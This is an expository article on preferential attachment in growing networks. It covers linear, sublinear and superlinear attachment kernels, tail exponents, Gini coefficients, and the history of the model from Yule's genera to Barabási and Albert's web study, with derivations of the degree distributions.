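# Linear, Sublinear and Superlinear Preferential Attachment, and When One Holder Takes Nearly Everything

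## Growing networks and the rule that places each new link

Preferential attachment is a rule of growth in which new links in a network, or new units of some resource, tend to go to holders that already have many. It is also called cumulative advantage, the Yule process, the Matthew effect and "the rich get richer". The British statistician Udny Yule worked it out in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert gave it its present name in 1999, when they applied it to the World Wide Web. If the preference is strong enough, one holder ends up with nearly everything, while a weak preference leaves many holders with modest amounts.

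A network is a set of nodes joined by links. The degree of a node, written $k$, is the number of links it has. When links have a direction, as when a new paper cites an old one, the in-degree, which is the number of links that point to the node, is usually what matters. The degree distribution $n_k$ is the fraction of nodes that have degree $k$. A hub is a node whose degree is far above the average.

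The growth rule itself is a function called the attachment kernel, $A_k$. It gives the weight of a node of degree $k$ in the draw for the next link, and the node's chance of getting that link is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In 2000 Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, worked out what happens for the family

$$A_k = k^{\gamma},$$

and much later work has kept to it. The power γ is the attachment exponent. At γ = 0 degree makes no difference. At γ = 1, the linear kernel, a node with twice the links has twice the chance. At γ = 2 it has four times the chance, and at γ = 1/2 only about 1.4 times. Kernels with γ below one are sublinear and those with γ above one superlinear. (Other authors speak of a preference function or a feedback function, and write the exponent as α, β, δ or p.)

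### One more link on a four-node star

In a star of four nodes, the centre has degree 3 and each of the three outer nodes has degree 1. A fifth node arrives with one link to place. The centre's weight is $3^\gamma$ and each outer node's weight is 1, so the centre gets the link with probability $3^\gamma/(3^\gamma+3)$. This probability is 37% for γ = 1/2, 50% for γ = 1 and 75% for γ = 2.

Then a sixth node arrives, and the centre's chance now depends on who got the previous link.

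| Kernel | Centre's chance of the first new link | Chance of the second, if the centre got the first | Chance of the second, if an outer node got the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/2 | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| γ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| γ = 2 | 75% | 80% | 56% |

The gap between the last two columns measures the feedback. Whether the centre wins or loses one draw changes its chance of winning the next by 5 percentage points under the square-root rule, 12.5 under the linear rule and 24 under the quadratic rule.

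In the first row, the centre's chance falls even though it wins a link, because its weight rises only from 1.73 to 2 while the newcomer adds a full unit to the outer nodes' total. Under the linear rule, the centre's weight and the outer total both rise from 3 to 4. Under the quadratic rule, the centre's weight rises from 9 to 16 while the outer total rises from 3 to 4. Krapivsky and colleagues use the formula $n^\gamma/(n+n^\gamma)$ for the centre's chance in a star with $n$ outer nodes. With a thousand outer nodes, it gives 3%, 50% and 99.9% for the three rules respectively. Under the linear rule, the chance stays at 50% only until the centre misses a link. It then drops, and on average keeps dropping, because every newcomer adds weight of its own.

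Krapivsky and colleagues studied a growing network in which the chance that a new node links to an existing one is proportional to the existing node's number of links raised to the power γ. When γ is below one, hubs stay relatively small. When γ equals one, a few nodes become very large hubs and the degree distribution has a power-law tail. When γ is above one, a single node eventually links to nearly all the others.

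### Why γ is not the tail exponent

A distribution has a power-law tail when, for large $k$, the fraction of nodes with degree $k$ falls as

$$n_k \sim k^{-\nu}.$$

The power ν is the tail exponent. If ν = 3, nodes with 200 links are eight times rarer than nodes with 100, and nodes with 2,000 are eight times rarer than nodes with 1,000.

Both ν and γ are exponents that apply to degree, but γ describes a single draw, while ν describes the distribution of degrees after many draws. Most values of γ have no corresponding ν. A sublinear kernel produces a stretched exponential, which falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. A superlinear kernel produces one giant node and many nodes with hardly any links.

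Even at γ = 1, the attachment exponent does not fix the tail exponent ν. If every node gets a constant bonus λ, so that the kernel is $k + \lambda$, preference is still linear at high degree, but ν becomes 3 + λ, a standard result that *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth* (2012) restates. Krapivsky and colleagues showed that ν also shifts when a linear kernel is changed only for nodes of degree 1. Halving the weight of these nodes lowers ν from 3 to about 2.6, and other choices of weight can give any value above 2. The *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014), which accompanies the KONECT collection of network datasets, accordingly lists the attachment and tail exponents as separate statistics.

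Many papers write γ for the tail exponent, which this report calls ν, so a "γ of 2.5" in a table of network statistics is usually a value of ν. Some papers also count the nodes with degree *greater than* $k$ instead of equal to $k$, which lowers the exponent by one. *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks* (Boughen, Lee and Palacios Ramirez, 2025) does this, so it gives the Barabási–Albert network a tail index of 2, where the convention above gives ν = 3.

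### New arrivals, or a fixed set of holders

In the networks described so far, each new link comes with a new node, so the number of competitors keeps growing. In other problems, all the holders are present from the start and compete for units that arrive one at a time. Probabilists call this an urn process, or balls in bins. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira suggests thinking of the bins as rival products and the balls as customers.

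Suppose two holders have 3 units and 1 unit. The larger gets the next unit with probability 63% for γ = 1/2, 75% for γ = 1 and 90% for γ = 2. Because it already holds 75% of the total, its expected share falls under the sublinear rule, stays the same under the linear rule and rises under the superlinear rule. With $d$ bins that start with one ball each, the share of the fullest bin tends to $1/d$ when γ is below one and to 1 when γ is above one, according to *Weighing the "Heaviest" Polya Urn* (2014). At γ = 1 the share also converges, but to a random limit.

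The dividing line is γ = 1 in both settings, but the outcomes at and below it differ. In a fixed population with a linear kernel, the leader keeps a definite fraction of the total for ever. In a network that grows by the plain linear rule, the largest hub's degree increases only as the square root of the number of nodes, so its share shrinks towards zero. Below γ = 1, a fixed set of holders ends up equal, whereas a growing network always contains new nodes that have had no time to collect links. *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model* (2012) covers both settings with a single model in which each new ball starts a new bin with probability $p$, and setting $p = 0$ gives the fixed population.

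### What counts as a link

Anyone who wants to measure γ has to decide first what a link is, and the choice is less obvious than it sounds.

In a citation network, the nodes are papers and each link is one paper's reference to an earlier one. Krapivsky and colleagues include a paper's own outgoing link in its degree, so a new paper starts with degree 1. If degree counted only citations received, an uncited paper would have weight zero and could never be cited. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) studied 47 online networks in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* and avoided this problem by adding one to every degree. In their directed social networks, a link from A to B means that A follows B, and B's degree is based on its number of followers. In their communication networks, every message is a separate link, so ten emails from one friend count as much as one email from each of ten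 strangers.

In *Do the rich get richer?*, Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2013) made the opposite choice for payments, using the public record of all transactions in the digital currency Bitcoin. Their nodes are Bitcoin addresses, which work roughly like account numbers, though one person can have any number of them. They drew a link from one address to another if at least one payment had gone that way. An address's in-degree is therefore its number of distinct payers, and repeat payments from the same payer don't increase it. A transaction can have several senders and several recipients, and each pair gets a link, so a transaction with four inputs and three outputs can create twelve links.

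A unit of money has a holder rather than a link, and the holder's balance takes the place of $k$. Kondor and colleagues counted each unit that a payment added to a balance as a separate event, all at the same moment. This stretches the model somewhat, because citations are permanent, whereas an owner can empty an address overnight and the measurement covers only increases. Payment links also fall out of use. *The rich still get richer* (Kondor, Bulatovic and colleagues, 2021), a later study of a far larger Bitcoin record, also tested links that expire after one day or thirty days without a repeat payment, and the best-fitting exponents for Bitcoin hardly changed.

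### The Gini coefficient and the top share

Figures on concentration usually come as a top share or a Gini coefficient, and neither of these is an exponent. The top share is the fraction of the total that the largest holder has, or the ten largest, or the richest one per cent. The Gini coefficient sums up the whole distribution in one number, from 0 when all holdings are equal to 1 when one holder has everything. With holdings sorted from smallest to largest, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, it is

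$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

For the four-node star, with degrees 1, 1, 1 and 3, this gives 36/24 − 5/4 = 0.25. The top share is one half, because the centre has three of the six link ends.

A high Gini is not reliable evidence of a strong kernel, partly because the Gini depends heavily on whether it counts all links or only incoming ones. In a very large star, where one node has taken every link, the Gini of total degree is only 0.5, because the outer nodes have half of all the link ends. The Gini of incoming links alone is close to 1. *The Problem of Action at a Distance in Networks* (Kunegis, Karimi and Sun, 2014) gives a limit of one for a large undirected star, which by the formula above is right only for incoming links. The degree distribution that Krapivsky and colleagues derived for the linear kernel gives a Gini of about 0.42 for total degree and 0.84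 for incoming links. An ordinary linear network measured by incoming links can therefore have a higher Gini than a complete star measured by total degree.

Even with a single way of counting, the Gini can vary widely under linear preference. *The Price-Pareto growth model of networks with community structure* (2025) gives a closed formula for a model descended from Derek de Solla Price's linear rule for citations. In a large network the Gini approaches $1/(2-r)$, where $r$ sets how steeply in-degree falls from the top-ranked node downwards. That limit is 0.56 when $r$ is 0.2 and 0.83 when $r$ is 0.8.

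In real data, weaker preferential attachment can accompany greater inequality. For Bitcoin in 2013, Kondor and colleagues found an attachment exponent of about 1 for new payment links, with a Gini of 0.629 for in-degree. For balances, the exponent was lower, around 0.8, but the Gini was 0.985. No single exponent fits the balances well, so 0.8 is a rough average, though the 2021 study found a similar value of 0.85.

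When everything else stays the same, a larger preference exponent gives a larger Gini coefficient, as *A generalized theory of preferential linking* (2013) found in simulations of 10,000 nodes. The Gini is therefore useful for comparing two runs of one model, but it does not help much in comparing a payment system with a social network.

Top shares have the same weakness. *Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies* (2025) found that the ten richest Bitcoin nodes increased their shares of both the money and incoming payments between 2009 and 2023. This is consistent with a superlinear process heading toward a single winner, but a linear process can also produce very unequal shares. If two holders start with one unit each and γ = 1, every final split is equally likely, and the leader finishes with more than 90% in one run out of five. Krapivsky and colleagues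 found a similar ambiguity between sublinear and linear kernels in a set of 783,339 papers with 6.7 million citations. The most cited paper had 8,904 citations, about 0.13% of the total, which fits a sublinear kernel with γ ≈ 0.86 and a linear kernel with ν ≈ 2.5 equally well.

The full degree distribution contains more information than either summary, but often still not enough to identify the kernel. Krapivsky and colleagues found that, for degrees up to 1,000, the distribution barely changes as γ varies between about 0.8 and 1. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) showed that a slightly superlinear network can look like a power-law network at any size that real networks reach. Boughen and colleagues do recover a kernel from a single snapshot, but they have to assume that preferential attachment built the network.

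That assumption can be wrong. In *The Yule distribution and frailty*, de Blasio and Aalen (2007) gave each node a fixed rate of attracting links, which varied between nodes, with no feedback. With a suitable spread of rates, they got the same degree distribution as the linear rule, so the degree distribution alone cannot distinguish the two processes. Records of when each link appeared provide more evidence. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser used such records to compare each node's degree when 75% of the links were in place with the number of links it gained afterwards. This kind of comparison can still mislead. When de Blasio and Aalen plotted new links against existing ones over a single short interval, their feedback-free network looked just like preferential attachment, because the nodes with high rates had already collected the most links. To separate the two processes, they suggest comparing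 growth rates over several successive intervals, or looking at which nodes link to which.

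## 1925 to 1999: the linear rule in species, words, citations and the web

Between 1925 and 1999, researchers in four fields arrived at the linear kernel, γ = 1. All of them started from similar data, in which most holders had one or two units and a few had hundreds.

### Species in a genus, 1925

Yule (1925), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, worked from counts supplied by the botanist J. C. Willis. In the leaf beetles (Chrysomelidae), 9,997 species fall into 627 genera. Of these genera, 215 contain one species, 90 contain two and 38 contain three, but 16 contain more than 100. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the counts lie close to a straight line for genera of up to about 100 species, as a power law would.

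Yule assumed that every species has the same constant chance per unit of time, $s$, of producing a new species in its own genus. Every genus also has a constant chance, $g$, of producing a new genus, which starts with one species. He assumed no preference for large genera, but because every species in a genus can produce another, the genus gains species at a rate proportional to its size, which is the linear kernel. A genus with ten species gains new ones, on average, ten times as fast as a genus with one.

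A genus of age $x$ contains $e^{sx}$ species on average. Among genera of exactly that age, each size is rarer than the size below it by a fixed factor, so very large genera are scarce. The ages vary as well. The number of genera grows exponentially at rate $g$, which means that the proportion with age $x$ falls as $e^{-gx}$. When Yule averaged over all ages, he obtained a distribution with a power-law tail and

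$$\nu = 1 + \frac{g}{s}.$$

For the leaf beetles he estimated $s$ at 1.925 times $g$, which gives ν ≈ 1.52.

The formula describes the state after infinite time, so Yule also calculated the distribution at finite times. He set the free constants to match the number of single-species genera and the mean genus size, then compared the rest of the distribution with the data. For leaf beetles, the calculation gives 85.6 genera with two species, 48.9 with three and 23.6 with more than a hundred, compared with 90, 38 and 16 in the data. If the model were right, chance alone would produce a fit at least this poor 74% of the time. The figure was 96% for lizards, 39% for longhorn beetles and 18% for snakes.

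The agreement is good for such a simple model, but it requires the leaf beetles to have started from about 65 genera at once, and Yule admitted that such results were hard to interpret. He also suggested that taxonomists might split genera they find unwieldy, which would leave fewer very large ones. Biologists still have to allow for inconsistent taxonomic practice, according to *Reading Yule in light of the history and present* (2024).

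### Words in a text, 1955

The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out in *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955) to explain why the same shape of distribution appears in word frequencies, papers per scientist, city populations, incomes and species per genus.

James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a standard example for word frequencies, has 260,430 words, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Zipf law*. Tinteán's *Joyce and Mathematics* (2014) gives 2,653 occurrences for the tenth most common word, 265 for the hundredth, 26 for the thousandth and 2 for the ten-thousandth. Rank multiplied by frequency is roughly constant, which linguists call Zipf's law. If the word of rank $r$ occurs $C/r$ times, then about $C/K$ words occur more than $K$ times, and the number that occur exactly $K$ times falls as $K^{-2}$, a power-law tail with ν = 2.

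Simon imagined a text that grows one word at a time. With probability $a$, the next word is one that has not appeared before. With probability $1-a$, it repeats an old word, and each old word's chance is proportional to the number of times it has already occurred. (Copying a word from a random position in the text so far would have the same effect.) The tail exponent is

$$\nu = 1 + \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

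If one word in ten is new, ν is 2.11, and if one in a hundred is new, it is 2.01. Both are close to 2, the value for Zipf's law. In the model, the share of the vocabulary that occurs only once is $1/(2-a)$, slightly more than half when new words are rare.

The rule applies to cities if each new inhabitant founds a town with probability $a$ and otherwise joins an existing city with probability proportional to its population. *A classification of the natural and social distributions Part 2* (2016) notes that Simon called the resulting distribution "the Yule distribution".

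Simon's two assumptions do not hold equally well for real texts. *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) reports that repetition is roughly proportional to past use, except for the most and least frequent words, but that the rate of new words is not constant. The changing rate affects the tail exponent, because ν depends only on $a$ in Simon's formula.

### Citations of a paper, 1965 and 1976

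Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, reported in 1965 that the distribution of citations to scientific papers has a power-law tail. In 1976 he explained the tail with Simon's model and proposed the name "cumulative advantage process", as Simkin and Roychowdhury recount in *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of scientists' repeated rediscovery of the idea.

Price made a paper's chance of receiving the next citation proportional to its citations so far plus one, so that uncited papers could get a first citation. If each new paper cites $m$ earlier papers, its arrival adds $m+1$ units of weight to the system: $m$ go to old papers and one belongs to the newcomer. This is Simon's model with $a = 1/(m+1)$, so

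$$\nu = 2 + \frac{1}{m}.$$

With ten references per paper, ν is 2.1.

### Links on the web, 1999

The physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, reported power-law tails in several large networks. They measured the exponent ν as 2.1 for 325,729 web pages, 2.3 for 212,250 film actors linked by shared films, and roughly 4 for the 4,941 nodes of the power grid in the western United States. For citations they quoted an earlier estimate of 3. Researchers later disputed whether all of these tails are true power laws. Still, the standard network models of the time could not produce large hubs, because they started with a fixed number of nodes and placed links without regard to degree, which makes highly connected nodes exponentially rare.

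Barabási and Albert began with a few nodes and added one more at every step. Each new node linked to $m$ different existing nodes under the linear kernel $A_k = k$.

Simulations with $m = 5$ gave a tail exponent of 2.9 ± 0.1, and their approximate calculation gave exactly 3 for any $m$. They then tested the model without preference and without growth. When new nodes linked to existing nodes with equal probability, the degree distribution fell exponentially and the hubs disappeared. When the number of nodes stayed fixed and only links were added, a power law appeared early on but did not last, because the network filled up until every node was linked to every other. They concluded that a stable power law needs both growth and preference.

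Barabási and Albert's model had already been published under other names. A new node with one link adds two link ends, one on itself and one on an old node. If each node is a word and each link end is an occurrence of that word, half of all occurrences introduce new words. This is Simon's model with $a = 1/2$, for which his formula gives ν = 3. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) also sets out this equivalence. Barabási and Albert's reference list contains no work by Yule, Simon or Price. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) attributes much of their paper's influence to its appearing just as the internet was producing large networks and data about them.

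For the web, Price's older formula comes closer to the measured ν than Barabási and Albert's model does. The pages in their sample had an average of 5.46 links each. With that as $m$, Price's formula gives ν = 2.18, close to the measured 2.1, while their model gives 3. This single match is weak evidence for Price's version. Barabási and Albert knew that 3 did not fit every network, and they suggested that treating a fraction $p$ of the links as directed would lower ν to $3-p$.

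### The rate equation

Yule, Simon and Price each solved a particular linear model. In 2000, Krapivsky and colleagues wrote a rate equation for the number of nodes of each degree, a method that also handles other kernels. Krapivsky and Redner then developed it for a general kernel $A_k$ in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*.

Suppose that one node arrives at each step and places one link. Let $N_k$ be the expected number of nodes with degree $k$ after $t$ arrivals, and let $W = \sum_j A_j N_j$ be the total weight of all nodes. A single step can change $N_k$ in three ways:

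- A node of degree $k-1$ gets the link and now has degree $k$. This happens with probability $A_{k-1}N_{k-1}/W$.
- A node of degree $k$ gets the link and now has degree $k+1$. This happens with probability $A_kN_k/W$.
- The newcomer itself arrives with degree 1, which adds one to $N_1$ and leaves the other counts alone.

Together these give

$$\frac{dN_k}{dt} = \frac{A_{k-1}N_{k-1} - A_kN_k}{W} + \delta_{k1},$$

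where $\delta_{k1}$ is 1 for $k = 1$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_0$ is zero.

If the kernel grows no faster than linearly, the network settles into steady growth, in which every $N_k$ increases in proportion to $t$. The total weight does so too. Writing $N_k = n_k t$ and $W = \mu t$, where μ is the average weight per node, removes time from the equation:

$$n_1 = \frac{\mu}{\mu + A_1}, \qquad n_k = n_{k-1}\,\frac{A_{k-1}}{\mu + A_k}.$$

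Once μ is known, the distribution follows one degree at a time. For most kernels, μ is hard to find because it is an average over that same distribution.

The linear kernel avoids this difficulty. When $A_k = k$, the total weight is the sum of all degrees. Every link has two ends, so this sum grows by 2 at each step and μ = 2. The first values are

$$n_1 = \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad n_3 = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{15}.$$

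In general each value is $(k-1)/(k+2)$ times the one before. Most of the factors cancel when multiplied out, which leaves

$$n_k = \frac{4}{k(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

For large $k$ this is close to $4/k^3$, so ν = 3.

The first value is easy to check. If two thirds of the nodes have degree 1, they hold $2t/3$ of the $2t$ link ends, so the next link goes to one of them with probability 1/3. Each step therefore adds one node of degree 1 and, with probability 1/3, raises an existing one to degree 2. The number of nodes with degree 1 grows by 2/3 per step on average, which keeps their share at two thirds.

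Hubs are rare under this formula. Summing it from degree $k$ upward gives the fraction of nodes with at least $k$ links, $2/[k(k+1)]$, which is 1.8% for ten links and 0.02% for a hundred. In a network of a million nodes, about 200 have at least a hundred links, and the largest hub has about 1,400.

### The advantage of arriving early

All nodes in this model follow the same rule, so differences in degree can come only from luck and time of arrival. Consider a node that arrived when the network had $t_i$ nodes. When the network has $t$ nodes, the node gets the next link with probability $k/2t$. Its expected degree therefore grows half as fast as the network in percentage terms: when the network grows by 1%, the node gains about 0.5%. Starting from one link, this gives

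$$\langle k \rangle = \left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/2}.$$

In a network of a million nodes, the expected number of links is 100 for the 100th arrival, ten for the 10,000th and two for the 250,000th. Barabási and Albert tracked two simulated nodes, one added at step 5 and the other at step 95, and both followed the square-root law. Under this law, the earlier node's expected degree stays about 4.4 times the later node's as the network grows.

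Early nodes have some advantage even without preference, because they have taken part in more draws. With γ = 0, where degree makes no difference, Krapivsky and Redner's solution gives an expected degree of $1 + \ln(t/t_i)$. The 100th of a million nodes would then have about ten links, compared with 100 under linear preference.

Luck also matters, but mostly among the early arrivals. Krapivsky and Redner showed that the link counts of nodes of the same age follow a geometric distribution, as Yule had found for genera. The 100th arrival in the million-node network has a 37% chance of having more than 100 links and a 1% chance of still having only one. The 10,000th arrival has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of having more than 100 links. The average node with exactly 100 links arrived within roughly the first 0.1% of the network's history.

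Yule drew a similar conclusion about genera. If species arise 1.5 times as fast as genera, a genus with ten species is on average 3.22 doubling periods old (a doubling period is the time in which the average genus doubles in size), and a genus with a hundred species is on average 6.40 periods old, only about twice the age.

Barabási and Albert also used the growth law to derive the tail exponent quickly. If chance plays no part, the nodes with more than $k$ links are exactly the ones that arrived before $t/k^2$. They make up a fraction $1/k^2$ of all nodes, so the fraction with exactly $k$ links falls as $2/k^3$. The exponent is right, but the coefficient should be 4, because ignoring chance leaves out nodes that arrived slightly too late but passed $k$ links by luck, and these outnumber the early nodes that were unlucky and fell short.

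The same argument covers all four models. If a holder's expected size grows as $(t/t_i)^b$, where $t$ counts the holders, then

$$\nu = 1 + \frac{1}{b}.$$

| What the holder collects | Growth power $b$ | Tail exponent ν | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species in a genus | $s/g$ | $1 + g/s$ | 1.52 for leaf beetles |
| Occurrences of a word | $1-a$ | $1 + 1/(1-a)$ | 2.11 if one word in ten is new |
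| Citations of a paper | $m/(m+1)$ | $2 + 1/m$ | 2.1 with ten references per paper |
| Links of a web page | $1/2$ | 3 | 3 for any number of links per newcomer |

So the heavier the tail, the larger the advantage of arriving early. When ν is close to 2, a holder's expected size grows almost in proportion to the whole system.

### Changing the tail without leaving the linear rule

The rate equation shows why a constant added to the linear kernel shifts ν by the same amount. Krapivsky and Redner wrote this kernel as $A_k = k + w$ and motivated it by letting a node's incoming links and its one outgoing link carry different weight. The total weight is now the sum of the degrees plus $w$ for every node, so μ = 2 + $w$. For large $k$ the recursion gives

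$$\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}} = \frac{k-1+w}{k+2+2w} \approx 1 - \frac{3+w}{k}.$$

A power law $k^{-\nu}$ falls by a factor of about $1-\nu/k$ from one degree to the next, so $\nu = 3 + w$. The constant $w$ can take any value above −1, because at $w = -1$ new nodes could never gain a second link.

| Added constant $w$ | Tail exponent ν | Nodes with one link | Expected degree of the 100th arrival among a million |
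|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 2.5 | 75% | 233 |
| 0 | 3 | 67% | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 42 |
| 10 | 13 | 52% | 14 |

The constant $w$ lowers a hub's chance of getting the next link because it also adds to the weight of the many newcomers. A hub with 1,000 links has almost the same weight whether $w$ is 0 or 10, but the total weight is six times as large with $w = 10$, so the hub's chance is about a sixth of what it is with $w = 0$.

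This also explains why Price's model and the Barabási–Albert model predict different tails. Suppose every paper makes $m$ references and starts with a weight of $c$, and each citation adds one. The average weight per paper is $m + c$, and the tail exponent ν is $2 + c/m$. Price set $c = 1$. In the Barabási–Albert model, a node's degree includes its own $m$ outgoing links, so $c = m$ and ν is always 3. If each paper makes ten references, ν is 3 only if an uncited paper starts with a weight of ten, which means it needs ten citations to double its chance of getting the next one.

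Krapivsky and Redner also found the exact exponent for a kernel that departs from $A_k = k$ only in $A_1$, the weight of nodes with a single link. The average weight per node is then 2, the value for the plain linear rule, plus a correction for the nodes of degree 1:

$$\mu = 2 + (A_1 - 1)\,n_1, \qquad n_1 = \frac{\mu}{\mu + A_1}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\mu(\mu-1) = 2A_1$. The tail exponent is again 1 + μ, so

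$$\nu = \frac{3 + \sqrt{1 + 8A_1}}{2}.$$

With $A_1 = 1$ this gives ν = 3. Raising $A_1$ to 3 gives ν = 4, and lowering it to 0.1 gives ν ≈ 2.17. As $A_1$ approaches zero, ν approaches 2. The hubs have the same weight in every case, but when nodes with one link attract hardly any new links, more links go to nodes that already have several.

Small differences in ν also produce large differences in the size of the largest hub. Krapivsky and colleagues found that the largest degree grows as $t^{1/(\nu-1)}$. Leaving out constant factors, the largest hub among a million nodes has about 100 links for ν = 4, about 1,000 for ν = 3 and about 100,000 for ν = 2.2. A kernel that is linear at high degree can produce any of these values. Measuring γ = 1 therefore gives little indication of the largest hub's size without also measuring how quickly nodes with few links gain more.

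### Why γ = 1 is a borderline case

Krapivsky and Redner call the linear case marginal, and the recursion shows why. For the kernel $k^\gamma$ with γ between zero and one, the ratio of neighbouring values at large $k$ is approximately

$$\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}} \approx 1 - \frac{\gamma}{k} - \frac{\mu}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

At γ = 1 both corrections shrink as $1/k$ and add up to $(1+\mu)/k$, which gives a power law with ν = 1 + μ. The average weight μ depends on the whole kernel, so even the weights at degree 1 or 2 affect the tail exponent.

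For any γ below one, $\mu/k^\gamma$ becomes much larger than $\gamma/k$ as $k$ grows, and the distribution then falls faster than any power law. Details at low degree still change μ, but no longer the general form of the tail. Above γ = 1 the calculation fails at an earlier step, where it assumes that the total weight is $\mu t$ with a constant μ. This cannot hold if one node has a fixed share of the links, because its weight is proportional to $t^\gamma$, which grows faster than $t$.

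So an exact power law requires a kernel that is linear at high degree. Simple behaviour can produce such a kernel without any tuning, which may help explain why so many systems sit exactly on the borderline between sublinear and superlinear attachment. In Yule's model, for example, every species has the same chance of producing a new one, so a genus gains species in proportion to the number it has. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) points out that linking to a neighbour of a randomly chosen node favours nodes of high degree.

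### Why ν stays above 2 under steady growth

The exponent ν stays above 2 for any adjustment of a linear kernel, as long as each newcomer brings a fixed number of links. With one link per newcomer, the average degree is 2, which is finite. A distribution that falls as $k^{-2}$ or more slowly would have an infinite average, because the sum of $k\,n_k$ keeps growing as higher degrees are included.

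The growth law leads to the same limit. At ν = 2 the growth power $b$ would be 1, and the $i$-th node to arrive would have about $t/i$ links. The sum over all nodes would be

$$t\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}\right) \approx t \ln t,$$

but the network has only $2t$ link ends to share out.

Yule's beetles have ν ≈ 1.52 because their growth is not steady in this sense. Species multiply 1.925 times as fast as genera, so each time the number of genera doubles, the number of species eventually rises almost fourfold. The average genus therefore grows without limit, which allows the exponent to fall below 2. Simkin and Roychowdhury compared this with a modified model in which each species, rather than each genus, has a chance $g$ of founding a new genus. The numbers of genera and species then grow in proportion, and the exponent becomes $2 + g/s$, which is too high to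 match the value of about 1.5 in Willis's data.

Simon's model has the same limit when applied to texts. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) points out that it always gives a rank exponent (the power with which frequency falls with rank) below 1, which is equivalent to ν above 2. But English and Spanish texts can have rank exponents above 1, according to *Dynamics of text generation with realistic Zipf distribution*, which therefore lets the rate of new words decline as the text gets longer. Simkin and Roychowdhury note that Simon had already solved this variant. If the vocabulary grows as the power $h$ of the length of the text, with $h$ below 1, the tail exponent ν is $1 + h$. For $h = 0.8$, doubling the length of the text adds only 74% to the vocabulary, and ν falls to 1.8. Existing words are still reused according to the linear rule, but new words appear more and more slowly,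 so the established words make up a growing share of the text.

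## 2000: sublinear rules and the disappearance of large hubs

In 2000, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found that when γ is below one, the degree distribution no longer follows a power law and the large hubs disappear. In a network of a million nodes, the largest hub has about 1,400 links under the linear rule but only about 50 under the square-root rule, γ = 1/2. The three also found a formula for the whole degree distribution that is exact except for one constant, which must be computed numerically.

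### The general solution

The rate equation gives each $n_k$ as $A_{k-1}/(\mu + A_k)$ times the value before it, starting from $n_1 = \mu/(\mu + A_1)$, where μ is the average weight per node. Multiplying these ratios together and dividing each factor by its own $A_j$ gives

$$n_k = \frac{\mu}{A_k}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+\mu/A_j}.$$

The product is the fraction of nodes with more than $k$ links, written $n_{>k}$ below. As Gao, van der Vaart and colleagues (2017) point out in *Consistent Estimation in General Sublinear Preferential Attachment Trees*, degrees rise one link at a time, so a node has more than $k$ links exactly when it once received a link while it had $k$. Each step adds one node and one link, so in steady growth $n_{>k}$ equals the share of new links that go to nodes of degree $k$, which is $A_k n_k/\mu$. Therefore, of the nodes with at least $j$ links, a fraction $1/(1+\mu/A_j)$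 have more than $j$. Multiplying these fractions from $j = 1$ to $k$ gives $n_{>k}$.

The remaining unknown, μ, follows from the condition

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+\mu/A_j} = 1.$$

The left side is the average number of incoming links per node, which must equal 1 because each new node adds one link. Raising μ lowers every term, so only one value of μ satisfies the equation.

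For $A_k = k^\gamma$, there is no known closed formula for μ between γ = 0 and γ = 1. But the weight $k^\gamma$ lies between 1 and $k$, and the average degree is 2, so μ lies between 1 and 2. Numerically, it rises smoothly from 1 at γ = 0 to about 1.33 at γ = 1/2, 1.80 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 1. Krapivsky and Redner calculated that μ is close to 1 + 0.508γ near γ = 0 and to 2 − 2.407(1 − γ) near γ = 1, so it rises almost five times as steeply near γ = 1 as near γ = 0.

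The case γ = 0 is a good check, because every node then has weight 1. The sum in the condition is a geometric series equal to 1/μ, so μ = 1, and the solution becomes

$$n_k = 2^{-k}.$$

Half of the nodes have one link, a quarter have two and an eighth have three. At the other end, setting γ = 1 and μ = 2 reproduces the linear result, $4/[k(k+1)(k+2)]$.

### From the product to a stretched exponential

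Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln n_{>k} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{\mu}{j^{\gamma}}\right).$$

Once $j$ is large, $\mu/j^\gamma$ is small, and the series $\ln(1+x) = x - x^2/2 + x^3/3 - \dots$ applies. (It fails for the first few values of $j$, but these only change a constant factor.) The exponent then splits into separate sums:

$$-\mu\sum_j j^{-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\mu^2}{2}\sum_j j^{-2\gamma} \;-\; \frac{\mu^3}{3}\sum_j j^{-3\gamma} \;+\;\dots$$

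The first sum grows without limit, and replacing it with an integral gives $k^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. If γ is above 1/2, then 2γ is above 1 and the second sum approaches a finite value, as do all the later ones. They too contribute only a constant factor. Putting back the $\mu/k^\gamma$ in front of the product gives

$$n_k \sim k^{-\gamma}\exp\left(-\mu\,\frac{k^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right), \qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1.$$

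This is the stretched exponential. At γ = 1 the first sum would be a logarithm, so its exponential would be a power law.

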